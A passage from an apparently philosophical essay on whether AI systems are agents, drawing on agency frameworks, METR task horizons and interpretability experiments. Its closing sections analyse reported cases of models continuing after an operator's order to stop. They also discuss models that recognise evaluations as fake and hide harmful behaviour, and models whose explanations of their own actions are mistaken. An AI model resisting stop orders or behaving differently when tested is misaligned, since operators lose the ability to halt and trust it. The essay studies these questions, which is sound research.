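| Goal-directedness | Borderline, since a simple rule predicts it just as well | Yes, and it compares the positions its moves lead to | Yes, it tries other means when one fails |
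| Autonomy | Runs unprompted but learns nothing | Waits for a game and learns nothing | Usually waits for a task, but learned most of what it does |
| Efficacy | Switches on the heating by itself | Affects only a board, often a virtual one | Changes files and sends messages, often under supervision |
| Planning | None | Searches ahead, but never learned to value a step for its results | Yes, if training rewarded the results of several steps |
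| Acting for reasons | None | None | Disputed |

Dung says that one system has more agency than another, without qualification, only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on some. By this rule, the language model might not have more agency than the thermostat, because the thermostat turns on the boiler without anyone's approval and the model may need permission to delete a file.

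That result suggests that a system's efficacy depends partly on how people have connected it to the world. Dung accepts that patients with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, lack efficacy although they are agents in every other respect. Such a patient can still refuse an operation by looking up or down, so a system doesn't need much efficacy to resist. For the program at the door, the last dimension matters most.

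### Reacting to prompts

Dung observes that ChatGPT starts acting only when someone gives it a prompt. Critics often go further and say that AI systems merely react to prompts.

This was a fair description of a chatbot that answered one question at a time, but it fits recent systems badly. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of the tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this at about three and a half minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put it at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Sixteen hours is about the longest that METR's current tasks can measure reliably.

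These figures measure how long a task would take a person, not how long a model runs without help, and a model may finish a day's task in minutes. But a task of that size involves many steps, and the prompt doesn't specify most of them. If a program crashes halfway through, the model reads the error message and tries something else, though the person who wrote the prompt knew nothing about the error. We need to refer to both the task and what the model found along the way to explain that step. A guard also starts work when someone tells him to, but we don't regard everything he does on his shift as a reaction to that instruction.

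METR's measurements of models on long tasks count against the claim that models only react. They don't show whether models have any goals of their own, because a model can carry out a long task that someone else gave it.

### Classifying agents and scoring intentions

Two proposals from 2026 address different questions, although they seem to offer a more exact answer. Fourie classifies agency by whether it is moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human. This gives eight combinations, of which he considers three conventional, three contested and two controversial. A company that signs a contract is a conventional case of collective, legal, non-human agency. A single AI system would fall under one of the two controversial combinations, as an individual, non-human agent that is either moral or legal.

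The typology, which isn't meant to measure anything, shows that a legislature could make a program legally answerable without deciding whether it has beliefs. This new legal status would change nothing inside the program, so it would not be evidence that the program acts for reasons.

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, do want to measure something. By "functional intentionality" they mean organised pursuit of goals, not the property of being about something. Their test has five parts, each scored from 0 to 4:

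- purpose, or keeping to a stable objective;
- foresight, or anticipating consequences;
- volition, or starting things without a prompt;
- temporal commitment, or holding to a plan despite interruptions;
- coherence, or choosing means that fit the ends.

Evaluators would give the system planning problems and tasks that involve several tools, disturb it while it worked, and average the five scores. An average below 1 puts a system at level 0, and 3.6 or more puts it at level 4, the highest. Chiappetta and Mahari want supervision to increase with the level, and suggest that developers could lower a system's level by limiting its memory or how far ahead it plans.

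They have no experimental results yet. Their only example is an imaginary contract-drafting program, which they score at about 3.0, or level 3. They describe the test as a proposal that still needs validation, and warn that a system might fake organised purpose during an evaluation.

The average also hides a difference that matters for resistance. A system that scores 0 on volition and 4 on everything else averages 3.2, while one that scores 3 on everything averages 3.0. Both are at level 3, but the first never does anything unprompted. The average may be good enough for deciding how closely to watch a system, but Chiappetta and Mahari recommend looking at the separate scores when choosing safeguards. Only the separate scores are useful for judging whether a system could object to an order.

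### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's comparison of stances into a calculation. We can explain a system's behaviour as that of a device, which follows a rule from input to output, or as that of an agent, which does what serves some goal. Each explanation makes the observed behaviour more or less probable. If A is its probability on the agent explanation and D its probability on the device explanation, and we start with no preference between them, then

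P(agent, given the behaviour) = A ÷ (A + D).

The test case was a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four balloons. A device chooses each move based on what kind of square is directly ahead and which way it moved last. With six kinds of square and four directions, a device needs a table of 24 entries, one for each situation, and about 280 trillion such tables are possible. An agent tries to reach one of the balloons by the shortest route but sometimes makes mistakes.

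The scores below are negative natural logarithms of D and A, so the lower score belongs to the explanation that predicted the moves better.

| What the triangle does | Device score | Agent score | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
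| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Sets off for one balloon, then goes to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, narrowly |

In the second row, the scores differ by 6.85, which makes the agent explanation about 940 times as probable as the device explanation. In the fifth row, the agent explanation is more probable only because Orseau and his co-authors allow an agent to change its goal occasionally. If the agent had to keep one goal throughout, the agent explanation would score 92.1 and the device explanation would be more probable.

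A thermostat is on the borderline between device and agent because the two explanations of it are about equally simple. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, contains a network that can play well without searching ahead. Describing that network as a device would mean listing an enormous number of connection strengths, whereas "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words. So a system that only reacts may still be easiest to explain as an agent.

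The result depends on which explanations we compare. The only goals considered were the four balloons, and the triangle that follows walls might have scored higher as an agent if staying near walls had also been a goal. Orseau and colleagues accept this, and call the probability subjective because it depends on what the observer already knows. Their method also uses only behaviour, so it may not distinguish the door that works out its answers from the one that looks them up in a long list, and we have to look inside the doors to tell them apart.

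### Changing what a model represents

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for every word or part of a word. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) searched these numbers for concepts that a model was using but had not written down. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they found the pattern that, averaged over a thousand sample texts, most directly raises the chance of that word appearing now or later. They could then use these patterns to identify the words a model was ready to produce.

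They also exchanged one concept for another. If *h* is the model's activity at some point, *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the patterns for two words, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the amounts of each pattern present, the altered activity is

*h* + (*c*₂ − *c*₁) *v*₁ + (*c*₁ − *c*₂) *v*₂.

Suppose that the activity contains 0.8 of "spider" and 0.1 of "ant". The exchange removes 0.7 of "spider", adds 0.7 of "ant" and leaves everything else alone. Here are some of the results:

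| Task | Exchange | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs | "spider" for "ant" | 8 | 6 |
| Finish a couplet whose first line ends in "night" | "fight" for "light" | "coming fight" | "morning light" |
| Choose A or B again, after choosing A with a happy result | "repeat" for "switch" | A | B |

The word "spider" appeared in neither the question nor the answer. In the couplet, the exchange changed a word before the rhyme, so the model had been choosing its words to fit a rhyme it had not yet written.

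In a larger trial with 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step, swapping that step for another produced the matching answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate step worked earlier in processing than swapping the answer, by about 17 per cent of the model's depth. This suggests that the model first represents the animal and then uses it to find the number, rather than the pattern for "ant" simply having some "6" mixed into it.

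Gurnee and colleagues also built representations of the intermediate steps by a different method and split each into two parts. The part made up of word patterns accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variation, but exchanging it changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials. Exchanging the much larger remainder changed the answer in 28 per cent of trials, and in only 6 per cent when they stopped the remainder from affecting the word patterns.

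An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that other researchers trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and changing that representation affected its moves. Freire and colleagues warn that finding information inside a model doesn't prove that the model uses it. Interventions like this one address that concern, because researchers change the information and observe the effect.

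These experiments provide evidence of the causal control that List requires. When the model chose between A and B, a state that represented switching made the difference to whether it switched. This control is modest, though, because the exchange often failed and picking a letter is very different from refusing an order.

Another of the experiments comes closer. Gurnee's group trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model also behaved better when nobody interrupted, though they hadn't trained it to. Patterns for words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared while it worked, and removing them undid most of the improvement. So what a model is disposed to say about its conduct can help control that conduct. But the pattern for "honest" may trigger good behaviour without being a reason for it. In the model at the door, one could replace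 the pattern for "unsigned" with the one for "signed". If the model then opened the door, recorded a signed order in its log and stopped looking for the captain, the pattern would be doing much of what a belief about the signature does.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, carried out this research on its own products, with some outside scrutiny before publication. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe several rounds of exchanges with one of the researchers, during which the report changed partly in response to their questions. They were interested in consciousness. According to global workspace theory in neuroscience, information becomes conscious when many processes in the brain can use it. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether a model experiences anything, and their evidence about control doesn't depend on the answer.

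### Shifting goals and mistaken explanations

Other evidence makes models look less like agents with settled aims. Freire and colleagues report that the values a model expresses can depend heavily on the wording of the question, and that a model can answer from several incompatible moral viewpoints. They also describe the facsimile problem, which is that a good answer to a moral question may come from reasoning about it or from reproducing similar answers in the training text.

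An agent can change its mind, as the triangle did on its way to the first balloon, but each change makes the agent explanation worse. If a model's aim varies each time someone rephrases the request, the phrasing predicts its behaviour better than any aim does. This weakens the agent explanation more when the new wording doesn't change what is at stake, as when the officer called the mob "visitors". Questions about values also mainly test what a model says, which may differ from what it does. A model might give inconsistent answers about the value of finishing a job and still finish every job, or it might praise persistence and give up at the first error.

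Models' explanations of themselves are also unreliable. In one of Gurnee's experiments, a model continued a passage with lines of a certain length, starting each new line in about the right place. Asked how long a line was, it answered 46 characters. When the researchers swapped numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties, the model answered 65 but still broke its lines where it had before. The results were similar across eleven passages. In another experiment, swapping "Spanish" for "French" made the model say that a Spanish passage was in French, and name Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

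So one process can govern what a model does while another produces its explanation. If the door model writes "I refused because the order was unsigned", that doesn't establish that the missing signature influenced the refusal. The model may still have had a reason. People also give sincere but mistaken accounts of why they did things. And in the spider question, the state that the researchers could read as a word also led to the answer. A model's explanation is probably more trustworthy when the model had to work something out than when it responded by routine. A refusal could be of either kind, and we could find out which only by intervening.

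### Three readings of apparent resistance

Developers and testers have reported cases in which models acted against their instructions. Fourie treats one such case as anecdotal evidence of instrumental goals, which a system pursues because they help it reach other goals.

Suppose the model at the door is checking a queue of visitors when its operator orders it to stop, and it carries on. It may be pursuing the goal of checking everyone, which stopping would prevent. It may be imitating the many stories in its training text about machines that refuse to be switched off. Freire and colleagues mention Murray Shanahan's milder version of this reading, which treats whatever a model says as role-play. Or, if training rewarded the model for finishing its tasks, it may have acquired a habit of continuing that no longer depends on what continuing achieves.

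A single incident will usually fit all three readings, but they predict different things when the situation changes:

| Change | Pursuit of the goal | Imitation of a defiant machine | Habit from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short stop would let the model check everyone sooner | Stops | Carries on | Carries on |
| The order looks like a dull maintenance notice, not a scene from a film | Carries on | Stops | Carries on |
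| The task is unlike any on which training rewarded persistence | Carries on | Carries on | Stops |

With enough trials, researchers could score the three readings by how well each predicted the model's behaviour, much as Orseau and colleagues scored devices and agents. They could also alter the model's internal representations. If the model stops when they change its representation of the queue from "unfinished" to "finished", the goal is probably controlling it. If it stops when they remove a representation of the scene as a story, imitation is the more likely explanation.

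That second possibility complicates every test of this kind. Gurnee's group found that models sometimes represented an evaluation with words such as "fake" and "fictional", and that removing these representations could expose hidden harmful behaviour. A model may therefore behave well because it represents the situation as a test, or defy its operator because it represents the situation as fiction. Researchers need to know how a model represents the situation before drawing conclusions from its behaviour.

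These readings can also overlap. A model that imitates a conscientious guard well enough will stop briefly if that gets the queue checked sooner, because a conscientious guard would. If it keeps doing this in every setting, including those where a guard in a story would be expected to fail, then it has the goal, and imitation explains how it acquired it. Similarly, a goal that training produced by accident is still a goal if the model adjusts its behavior to reach it.

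Even a model that is clearly pursuing a goal may not be resisting its operator. It may treat the order to stop as just an obstacle to checking the queue, like a broken cable. To find out, researchers could send the same words from someone with no authority over the door, or add a good reason for stopping that has nothing to do with the queue. If neither change affects what the model does, it is treating the order as an obstacle. If it asks why it should stop, then stops when given a good reason but not when given a bad one, it is responding to the order as a demand.
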